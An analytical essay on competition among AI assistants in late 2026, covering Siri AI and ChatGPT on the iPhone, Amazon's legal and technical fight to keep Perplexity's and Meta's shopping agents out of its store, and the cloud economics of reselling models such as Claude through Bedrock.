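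Viticci's earlier column *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026) compared Apple's models to those from two years before. Apple can probably narrow that gap by distilling the stronger Gemini models that Google has released since June, but OpenAI cannot get Siri's privileges by improving GPT. This favours Apple on the iPhone, because it can buy or copy more of what it lacks than OpenAI can.

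OpenAI can still make the privileges matter less by having its agents do tasks through websites and connected accounts instead of the iPhone's apps. Text messages are harder to reach this way because Apple offers no such connection for them.

Other reviewers were mostly positive. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reviews. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, who had used Siri for little more than timers, now uses it for complex requests. David Pogue, a technology writer, says Siri replaces most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica was less impressed, finding it so similar to Copilot and Google's AI answers that it was hardly worth remarking on.

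Apple does not seem to have published any usage figures since Siri AI launched. The most useful figure would be how much less iPhone owners use ChatGPT once they have Siri AI. In July, Viticci expected Siri AI to seriously threaten OpenAI's hold on free ChatGPT users, who are the great majority. OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users came only two weeks after Siri AI's release, too early to test that prediction. If Viticci is right, OpenAI could lose many quick questions but keep most of its subscribers, who pay for the things Siri does badly.

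A popular Siri would also be expensive for Apple to run. Cunningham found that most requests fail without an internet connection, which means Apple's servers process most of them. Some of Apple's AI features, including image generation, have daily limits for this reason, and most paid iCloud+ plans include higher limits (Apple, 2026).

### How many devices can run it

Apple said in January 2026 that it had more than 2.5 billion active devices. The number of people using them is smaller, since someone with an iPhone, a Mac and a watch counts three times. Many of the devices are also too old to run Siri AI.

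| Device | Models that can run Siri AI |
|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and the iPhone 16 or later |
| iPad | Models with an M1 chip or later, and the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip |
| Mac | Models with an M1 chip or later, and the MacBook Neo |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby |
| Vision Pro | All |

The oldest iPhones on the list came out in September 2023. The list excludes the standard iPhone 15, released the same month, as well as HomePod speakers and Apple TV.

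The device must also be set to a supported language, which at launch meant English. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that these five languages were planned for October, and Apple announced more languages on October 26. German and Italian were not among the five, though Apple's other AI features support both.

Siri AI is not available in China, where Apple is still working through regulatory requirements. It is also unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, where Apple objects to what the law would require of it, though EU customers can use it on a Mac. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) lists it as available on watches in the EU, but Apple's Irish website lists it as unavailable on them.

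Finally, owners have to turn on Apple Intelligence, and those who dislike the new assistant can go back to what Apple calls "Siri Classic".

Apple does not seem to have published how many devices remain after these limits. The number must be well below 2.5 billion, which means many Apple devices lack Siri AI. It will rise as people replace old phones, and could jump if Apple reaches an agreement with EU or Chinese regulators.

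ChatGPT has fewer of these restrictions. It works on many iPhones that are too old for Siri AI, on iPhones in the EU and on Android. So although Apple makes the iPhone, OpenAI can offer its assistant to more phone owners than Apple can.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple also lets people use ChatGPT without leaving Siri. In the Siri app, they press and hold the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose Siri or ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). On a Mac, they can give ChatGPT a different voice from Siri's.

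Before Apple's June conference, other chatbots were rumoured to be joining ChatGPT. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, noted that Apple did not announce this. Cunningham's September review still mentions only ChatGPT.

The arrangement lets Apple cover one of Siri's weaknesses while giving up little. Someone with a hard question can get a better answer without leaving Apple's app. ChatGPT receives the question but doesn't get Siri's privileges, so it cannot search Spotlight for Ana's message or act in other apps.

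Adding Claude and Gemini would further improve Apple's bargaining position, because Apple could then drop any one of them. But the menu also lets people try a better assistant for free, and some may open ChatGPT directly next time, much as some people came to prefer Bing after trying it.

### Opening Siri to every app

At launch, Siri AI could act only in certain kinds of apps, for which Apple had written fixed templates. On November 3, Apple began testing a version without this restriction. Developers can now describe any action their app performs (Viticci, 2026, *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*). They can also add *skills*, text files with instructions for combining several actions.

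In one of Apple's examples, a user asks Siri to "send my favorite sneakers to my partner" and names a messaging app. Siri starts with only the names and short descriptions of the available skills. It picks one that fits and loads the full instructions, which can specify which action to use at each step, in what order, and what not to do. It then finds the sneakers in the shop's app, looks up the partner in Contacts and sends the details through the messaging app.

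Siri loads a skill's full text only when it needs it, so the model does not have to read every app's instructions for every request. Skills also let a developer do some of the reasoning in advance. A weaker model with good instructions may do as well as a stronger one that has to work out an unfamiliar app, at least on requests that the developer anticipated. Skills therefore give Apple an inexpensive way to rely less on the quality of its models.

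The update also gives Apple more influence over which apps people use. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions, quotes Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, who explains that people will often not have to name an app. During a ride, for example, Siri applies "change the ride address" to the app handling that ride. If someone with two taxi apps just asks for a taxi, Siri may have to choose between them.

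The developers Tsai quotes are mostly delighted, and one had not expected the change until Apple's next conference. Large companies have more to lose. A shop that sells advertising in its app, or suggests a second pair of shoes at checkout, earns less if Siri places the order without showing its pages. But a shop that blocks Siri may lose orders to competitors that allow it.

Developers' work for Apple could also help Apple's competitors. Steve Troughton-Smith, one of the developers in Tsai's collection, points out that Claude or Codex could read the same skill files. This is of limited use on an iPhone, because knowing how an app works does not give Claude permission to operate it. Outside agents have more freedom on a Mac.

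Few iPhone owners will notice Siri AI's app integrations before 2027. Developers can test them internally now but cannot submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring, according to *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026). *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the preview is restricted in the EU and has daily limits, and that heavier use will later incur charges.

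### Google and Samsung

Google owns both Android and its own AI model, and it gives other assistants more access to the phone than Apple does. Android owners can choose another default assistant in the settings and open it with the phone's usual button or gesture. That assistant can then read the screen when called.

Gemini still gets features that outside assistants don't. In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini would handle tasks such as ordering food or a taxi in selected apps while the phone's owner did something else. Gemini does this by using an app's ordinary screens. Apple's method is more orderly, but it depends on each developer writing App Intents.

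Google first offered the feature on its own Pixel 10 and on Samsung's Galaxy S26. It needs Samsung because most people who use Android have a phone that Google didn't make. Samsung's AI features rely largely on Gemini. Its co-chief executive, T. M. Roh, told Reuters in January 2026 that the company wanted them on 800 million devices by the end of the year, up from about 400 million, a target that counts the devices with the features rather than how much people use them.

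Samsung designs its phones and adapts Android for them, so it controls what the side button opens, even though Google controls the underlying operating system. Since early 2025, holding that button on new Galaxy phones has opened Gemini by default, where it used to open Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device with Gemini preinstalled, plus a share of Gemini's advertising revenue.

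Google pays Samsung to carry Gemini but charges Apple for the technology, mostly because a Galaxy owner uses Gemini under its own name. Google can later sell her a subscription or show her advertisements, which it cannot do through Siri. Samsung earns money now, but its customers are getting used to an assistant they could also use on a Pixel, a Motorola phone or an iPhone.

Samsung has tried to keep other options open. The Galaxy S26 also came with an assistant from the AI search company Perplexity, which has its own wake phrase, "Hey Plex". If Google offered worse terms, Samsung could give Perplexity or ChatGPT more prominence. Breaking with Google completely would be far harder, because outside China Samsung's phones depend on Google's app store, Maps and YouTube as well as Android. Google could give Pixel phones the best Gemini features first, but it would then reach fewer people.

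### OpenAI's plans for its own devices

OpenAI could get its own button and microphone by selling hardware. In 2025 it announced that it was buying io, a start-up founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*, 2026). The first product is supposed to be a speaker without a screen. Bloomberg reported that it has a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own (Constantin, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, 2026). TechSpot, also drawing on Bloomberg, gives a price above $300.

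Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and iPhone, thinks OpenAI is building hardware because of Apple's restrictions. He said in an interview that Apple's privacy rules stop OpenAI from reading iPhone data about what the user is doing (Edwards, 2026, *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*). According to 凤凰网's *iPod之父”：OpenAI曾邀乔纳森·艾维打造实体AI设备，因为苹果永远不会提供数据* (2026), Fadell guesses that the device will be a companion to the phone, in effect a smartphone without a screen. It would have its own GPS, microphones and cameras, and would send what it picks up through the owner's phone to an agent in the cloud.

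Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives another reason. He says AI needs a new kind of product because existing devices were made for people. A computer does the work of drawing a screen for a human, and an AI then has to read the information back off it. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI also hopes to move some of ChatGPT's simpler work from its servers to users' devices, which would make free users cheaper to serve. Apple already does this with its smallest models, and is unlikely to give OpenAI the same use of its chips.

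A speaker would let people talk to ChatGPT from across the kitchen, and it could listen and watch without Apple's permission. It would not help with Ana's text message, which would still be on the iPhone. Amazon has sold Echo speakers for more than a decade without gaining control of its customers' phones.

OpenAI would gain more from having its own phone. *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) relays a report in China's *Securities Times* that a subsidiary of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, has won the order to assemble one. The phone may have a custom MediaTek chip and go on sale in late 2027 or 2028. The report cites unnamed supply-chain sources, and the plan could easily change.

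Nobody outside the project seems to know what operating system the phone would use. If OpenAI used Google's version of Android, it would have plenty of apps from the start but would depend on a competitor, as Samsung does. If it built its own system, it could give ChatGPT every privilege that Siri has on an iPhone, but it would have to persuade banks, airlines and messaging companies to support a phone that hardly anyone owned yet, a problem Microsoft struggled with for years. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI has an agent that can use a restaurant's or airline's website when there is no app, but that would not make up for a missing banking app or move Ana's conversations off the iPhone.

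Even a good phone could take many years to become an important route to users. Google controls Android, has far more money than OpenAI, and has sold Pixel phones since 2016, but it still reaches most Android users through other manufacturers.

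## Owning the shop: Amazon and outside shopping agents

Amazon started selling its own phone in 2014 and stopped about a year later. But it owns the largest online shop in the United States, and other companies want their assistants to be able to use it. Since September 2026, Amazon has kept Meta's agent, Muse, out of that shop.

### What a shop adds to an assistant

Suppose someone says: "Get more of the dishwasher tablets I bought last time, and find me a pushchair for under $300."

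To order the tablets, the assistant needs to know which brand she bought, whether it is in stock and what her delivery address is. Amazon has all of this information if she bought them there. To choose the pushchair, the assistant has to compare products, and the best one may be in another shop.

| What the shop has | Where an outside agent could get it |
|---|---|
| Catalogue and reviews | Other shops, manufacturers' websites and search engines |
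| Live prices and stock | Only from each shop, by opening its pages or using data that it supplies |
| Purchase history | Partly from emailed receipts, or by asking the user |
| Stored card and address | From the user, who has to enter them only once |
| Delivery | From another retailer with its own warehouses, such as Walmart |
| Returns | From whichever shop sold the item |

Of these, payment details are the easiest to replace and fast delivery is the hardest. But a parcel from Amazon arrives just as quickly if Muse places the order, so Amazon's warehouses give its own assistant an edge only if Amazon can stop other assistants from ordering.

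### Alexa for Shopping, and Rufus before it

Amazon added an AI shopping assistant called Rufus to its app in 2024. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that 250 million customers had used it that year. In 2026 Amazon combined Rufus with Alexa under the name Alexa for Shopping. According to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026), more than 400 million customers used this assistant in the 12 months to October, and interactions grew by 570%.

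The 400 million must include people who used Amazon's assistant while it was still called Rufus. Amazon does not seem to have said what counts as using it, and the assistant is built into the shopping app, so tapping one suggested question may be enough. The 400 million is also a yearly count, so it can't be compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If each person used Amazon's assistant just once that year, it had about 8 million users in an average week. The real weekly number is surely higher, but Amazon hasn't published it.

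Amazon has made several claims about the effect on sales:

- Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and Rufus was on course to add more than $10 billion a year in sales (Jassy, October 2025).
- Customers complete three times as many purchases on devices with Alexa+ as they did with the old Alexa, as an Amazon director told the trade publication behind Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases using Alexa+* (2026).
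- American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't (Jassy, October 2026).

None of these claims comes with a published comparison group. People may ask the assistant about expensive items such as pushchairs but not about dishwasher tablets, which would make their orders larger even if its advice had no effect. Someone who asks about a product is also probably closer to buying than someone idly scrolling. The old Alexa was a poor way to shop, so three times as many purchases through Alexa+ could still be few.

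Amazon could measure the effect by hiding the assistant from a random group of customers. It may well have done so, because it described the $10 billion as "incremental", meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise. But without knowing Amazon's method, outsiders can't tell how much of the $10 billion the assistant caused.

### How an outside agent buys, and how a shop can stop it

Perplexity, the AI search company whose assistant Samsung added to the Galaxy S26, also makes a web browser called Comet. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When the user asks for dishwasher tablets, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The Assistant carries out the instruction, takes another screenshot and repeats the process until the task is done.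 The requests reach Amazon from the user's own computer and logged-in account, so they look much like requests from any other browser.

Muse instead browses from a computer in the cloud, which a shop can recognise more easily because few human customers shop from a data centre. The most reliable method is a connection that the shop provides, which gives the agent correct prices and a way to place orders, but the shop has to agree to it.

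A shop that doesn't agree can start with *robots.txt*, a public file that lists the automated visitors the site does not want. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon had added six AI-related bots to its list. Bots can ignore the file, though, and it is mostly aimed at those that copy pages in bulk.

The shop can also block requests based on their *user-agent string*, a label that a browser sends to identify itself. This works only if the agent labels itself accurately. Comet's Assistant had no label to distinguish it from a person, which became the central issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

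If labels fail, the shop can look for other signs of automation. Amazon added such a barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint Amazon later filed in court, within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the Assistant's label to avoid blocking. A shop could add puzzles and extra login checks, but these would annoy human customers too.

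### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that his company's AI products could not use Amazon's shop. It contacted him twice more in September 2025. On October 31, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop. Amazon sued a few days later.

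The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that customers could not give Perplexity permission to enter a shop that Amazon owned. Perplexity answered that passwords stayed on the customer's computer and that customers had the right to choose their own assistant. It added that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025). FindLaw reports that Amazon rejected this and said it was worried about a worse shopping experience.

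On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data those agents had collected. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that Chesney relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, the court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. The injunction against Perplexity never took effect because an appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

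That court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on what "access" means in the hacking law, which a person or company can break only by accessing a computer without authorization. Amazon argued that Perplexity did so because Perplexity's servers steered the Assistant. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's computers.

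The judges found that neither side's precedents closely matched this case. *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. The Assistant, for its part, does more than a browser that displays pages. The deciding fact was that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court held that the customer accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is a tool that helps her.

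Another reason Smith gave for reading the law narrowly is that it is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such statutes against liability. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its users might also be guilty of aiding the crime.

The court also found only weak evidence that Comet was harming Amazon. Amazon's witnesses wrote that the Assistant "may not select the best price", delivery method or product. Smith considered this too abstract to be strong evidence, partly because it was unclear whether customers would blame Amazon for the mistakes of an assistant they had chosen. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

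Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, call the decision an early and influential guide for retailers, but it is narrow. The court ruled on whether Amazon was likely to win under two hacking laws, given the facts it had so far. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

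Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation presumably concerns how Perplexity's servers interact with Amazon's. If Amazon can prove it, the August ruling could lose its main justification.

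So in December 2026 Perplexity has won the fight over the temporary ban but not the lawsuit, which is back before the lower court.

### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, less than two weeks after Muse launched. People who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent" that violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

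Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would use the shop, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Amazon also accused Muse of copying account data and of showing people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had written at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they are kept in secure storage that the agent can use without reading the contents. Meta's statement doesn't quite contradict Amazon's, because it is about who can see the passwords, while Amazon objects to Meta storing them at all.

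Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent before they take orders for it. Amazon had used almost the same words about Comet in 2025. The principle is reasonable, but Amazon has not always seemed to follow it. Its Buy For Me feature lets people buy from other brands' websites inside Amazon's app. CNBC reported in January 2026 that some small retailers had found their products there without their consent, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

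The Comet ruling may not protect Muse as well as it protects Comet. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, but Muse browses from a computer in Meta's cloud, so a machine that Meta provides communicates with Amazon's servers. Meta could argue that the user still gives the orders. Amazon does not seem to have sued Meta, and it may not need to while the technical block works. Amazon's terms bind its customers, not Meta, so a contract case against Meta would probably need a further claim, such as that Meta led customers to break those terms.

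According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. But Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to the Muse block by late November, with advertising and search as the main issues.

Each company can do without the other, but both would lose something. Muse can send its users to Walmart, though many of them would prefer Amazon's delivery. If Amazon refuses Muse's orders, some of those buyers will shop elsewhere. An agreement is difficult because both companies want to earn money from the same purchase. Meta wants a cut of the transaction, while Amazon charges sellers for a place in its search results. Engineers could probably solve the problems with passwords and labels, so it isn't surprising that the companies were still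 discussing advertising in November.

### What Amazon could lose in advertising

A search for "pushchair" on Amazon shows sponsored listings near the top, and sellers usually pay each time somebody clicks on one. A parent may pick from the first row, but an agent can read a hundred results in the time she takes to read five, and rank them by price, weight and reviews. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less easily swayed by advertisements designed for people.

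Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its two retail segments, North America and International, together earned $10.3 billion in operating income that quarter (Amazon, 2026). Not all advertising revenue is profit, but showing an advertisement costs far less than delivering a parcel. If half of the advertising revenue were profit, it would be $9.8 billion, equal to nearly all of the retail segments' operating income.

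Only part of the $19.6 billion is at risk. Some of it comes from commercials on Prime Video, which shopping agents don't affect, and people who browse the shop themselves will still see sponsored listings. If outside agents ignored every advertisement, and advertising revenue fell in proportion to the orders they placed, Amazon would lose up to $196 million a quarter for each 1% of orders placed this way. At 10%, it would lose up to $2 billion, about a fifth of its retail operating income, unless it found another way to charge for those orders.

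AI agents place a tiny share of orders today. They placed about one in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). At that rate, Amazon would lose about $3 million in a quarter.

But Manic also reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose. Someone who asks ChatGPT which pushchair to buy and then looks it up on Amazon still places the order herself, but she has little reason to consider the sponsored alternatives. So Amazon's advertising could suffer long before agents do much of the buying.

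Amazon's results don't show clear damage so far. Advertising grew 11% in the third quarter, less than analysts had forecast. Jassy said outside agents were not the cause and expected growth in the high teens for the holiday quarter. Amazon moved Prime Day from the third quarter to the second in most large countries, which took about four percentage points off total sales growth and may also have slowed advertising. But analysts knew about the move, so it doesn't explain why they expected more.

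Amazon's own assistant avoids the problem because Amazon decides what it recommends and can include sponsored products in its answers. Jassy expects some cooperation with outside agents but wants Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use to buy from Amazon. If customers choose it, Amazon keeps both the order and the advertising.

### Retailers that let the chatbots in

Other retailers chose to sell through the assistants. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart joined soon afterwards. Sellers still supplied and delivered the goods, and paid OpenAI a fee for each sale. In January 2026 Google introduced a common standard for purchases by agents, developed with Walmart, Target, Shopify and others, and Walmart began offering its products through Gemini.

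This decision is easier for a retailer much smaller than Amazon, because it has less advertising revenue to protect and because a customer ChatGPT sends to it might otherwise have gone to Amazon.

Instant Checkout did badly. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that people who could buy a product inside ChatGPT bought it only a third as often as those who had to click through to Walmart's website. Danker said this was partly because people had to buy one item at a time, when they wanted to fill a basket and receive one delivery. OpenAI moved away from running the checkout and left it to the shops. Walmart put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT so that customers could use their Walmart account and basket there.

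Walmart's comparison is more informative than Amazon's figures because the same shop sold to ChatGPT users in both ways. It still wasn't a randomized experiment, and the products offered inside ChatGPT may have been harder to sell. The checkout was also an early version with few features, and a more complete one might do much better.

Sending people to a shop's own website works well. Adobe, which sells web analytics software, tracks visitors who reach American retail sites from AI tools. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports Adobe's September comparison of these visitors with others.

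| Visitors from AI tools | Difference from other visitors |
|---|---|
| Share who buy something (the *conversion rate*) | 90% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 83% higher |
| Time on the site | 73% longer |
| Products added to the basket | 53% higher rate |
| Pages viewed per visit | 25% more |

Because revenue per visit rose slightly less than the conversion rate, the average order was probably about 4% smaller. AI tools seem to send people who are more likely to buy but don't buy more expensive things.

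Someone who has spent ten minutes discussing pushchairs with ChatGPT before clicking a link is close to a decision and might have bought one anyway, so the tools did not necessarily persuade anyone. The number of pages viewed suggests that these visitors still look around after they arrive, which is somewhat reassuring for a shop that sells advertising.

Visits to retail sites from AI tools were up 91% on Cyber Monday from the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). The growth rate doesn't show how large this traffic is, and the visits came from people clicking links rather than agents making purchases.

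### Are outside agents good enough yet?

Jassy told analysts on October 29 that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because Amazon had blocked the most popular of these agents five weeks earlier.

Few customers do seem to buy through outside agents. Even if Manic's figure missed nine out of ten agent orders because the agents didn't identify themselves, the true rate would be only about one in 600. Meta says shopping is already the top use of Muse, but the agent had only about 2.5 million daily users in October, and much of their shopping may be research rather than buying.

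It is harder to say why so few people buy this way, but distrust is part of the reason. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Better agents may change this only slowly, because people remember wrong orders more easily than correct ones.

Amazon is also partly responsible for the poor experience. Jassy complained in 2025 that many agents give wrong prices, delivery times and stock levels (Modern Retail, 2025), but Amazon has the correct information and could supply it. An agent that can't use the country's largest shop is less useful for shopping, so the low numbers are weak evidence of how popular agents would be if Amazon let them in.

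Walmart's experience is better evidence for Jassy's view, because Walmart cooperated with OpenAI and most people still preferred its website. Amazon's evidence that Comet gave customers a worse experience did not convince the Ninth Circuit, but the court was deciding whether Amazon needed urgent protection, not how well Comet works for shopping.

Convenience depends a lot on the purchase. An outside agent can hardly beat one tap in Amazon's app for the dishwasher tablets, but it could save the shopper an evening on the pushchair by comparing twenty shops overnight. Jassy leaves out the work of choosing a retailer when he makes the comparison with going "to a retailer directly". She may still prefer to pay on the shop's own page, as nearly everyone did on Black Friday.

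## Owning the cloud: Amazon, Microsoft and Google as sellers of models

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), signed a new agreement with Meta around the time Amazon's shop began blocking Meta's agent. Amazon listed the agreement among the highlights of its third-quarter 2026 results. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud all earn money from AI companies that compete with their owners.

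### Three ways to earn from another company's model

Labs train their models and run them for customers mostly on computers rented from cloud companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the public contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI has signed for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion. Oracle and Microsoft each have about $300 billion of the total, and Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs. The total includes some contracts at their maximum value, so the labs may spend less.

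A cloud company can also resell a lab's models to businesses and keep part of what they pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or 48% of the total, up from 11% in 2023.

Finally, a cloud company can own shares in a lab. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and their agreement caps its stake at 12%. Amazon seems to be close to the cap, because *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $6.2 billion of its older loans could not convert into shares without exceeding it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the expected valuation at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. At the lower figure, 12% would be worth $216 billion, about three times what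 AWS earns in a year at its current rate.

Amazon's gain on its Anthropic stake exists only on paper until Amazon sells. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. The gains also make Amazon's profits volatile. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell*, reported that Amazon's income from the stake exceeded its advertising sales in one quarter of early 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon's net income fell, mainly because the year-earlier figure had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

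Shares in a model developer protect a cloud company if it loses the other two kinds of income. If every Claude customer moved from AWS to Google Cloud, Amazon would lose its cut of those sales but would still own part of Anthropic.

### One payment through Bedrock

Bedrock is the AWS service through which businesses use AI models. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff. It already keeps its files on AWS, so its developers pick Claude from Bedrock's list. When someone asks for a summary of an accident report, the assistant sends the report to Bedrock, Claude writes the summary in Amazon's data centre, and AWS counts the tokens and adds the charge to the insurer's usual bill. According to Channel Post MEA's *Amazon and Anthropic Deepen their Collaboration*, Bedrock does most of this work on Trainium, a chip that Amazon designs.

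PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Anthropic first pays AWS for running Claude, and Amazon then gets roughly half of the remaining money.

The cost of running Claude for this insurer isn't public, but Anthropic's average gives a rough idea. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers, about 15% of its $16.3 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

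| If the insurer pays $100 | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for running Claude | $15 | – |
| Half of the remaining $85 | $42.50 | $42.50 |
| Total | $57.50 | $42.50 |

Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of its $57.50, while Anthropic has to pay to train its next model. All of Anthropic's computing cost about 55% of its revenue in that half-year, so training and other research took roughly another $40 of every $100 of revenue. Anthropic would spend that money with or without an extra sale through Bedrock, so each one is still worth having, but a direct sale at the same price is worth twice as much to it.

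If every cloud company took half, their combined share would have been about $3.3 billion in six months. Anthropic had forecast $1.9 billion for all of 2026, but it made that forecast before its sales rose sharply, and Google and Microsoft may have agreed to a smaller share than Amazon's.

The same $100 can also appear in two companies' accounts. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. Adding Anthropic's revenue to AWS's would therefore overstate how much businesses spend on AI.

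### Jassy's forecast of six to eight models

On October 29, Andy Jassy told investors that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the AWS service that rents out ordinary computers. He expects that within two to three years, six to eight models will each handle at least 95% of workloads, with some better at coding and others at images, speed or price. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy thinks most customers will use several models, often in the same application. Businesses would then want to buy and switch between models in one place, preferably near their data, and Amazon hopes to provide it.

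Jassy's example was TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models. People once expected it to dominate, but PyTorch is now much bigger. The example supports his point that early leaders can lose, though it is a poor example of many products sharing a market, since one leader mostly replaced another.

The first part of the forecast is plausible. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in early December, so several companies may soon have a model that can do most office work. Bedrock already offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceX and the Chinese company Z.ai.

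But business spending has not spread across AI labs as it would if Jassy's argument were right. In May 2026, The Information's *Tech Industry News* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a share that was rising. The figure exaggerates the concentration of business spending, because it leaves out Google and includes consumers' ChatGPT subscriptions. Still, two labs would struggle to keep so much of the revenue if companies already considered six models interchangeable for most work.

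The two findings could both be true, because 95% of workloads may be much less than 95% of spending. Suppose a company has 95 easy tasks that cost $1 each and 5 hard ones that cost $50 each. Any of six models can do the easy tasks, but only one can do the hard ones. The maker of that model gets at least $250 of the company's $345, or 72%.

Customers do seem to respond to price. Some moved to open models after Anthropic raised their costs, according to an article in The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI*. The number of tokens processed on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. If those companies are typical of Bedrock's customers, the average price of a token fell by more than half. Either a shift to cheaper models or price cuts on the leading ones would explain the drop.

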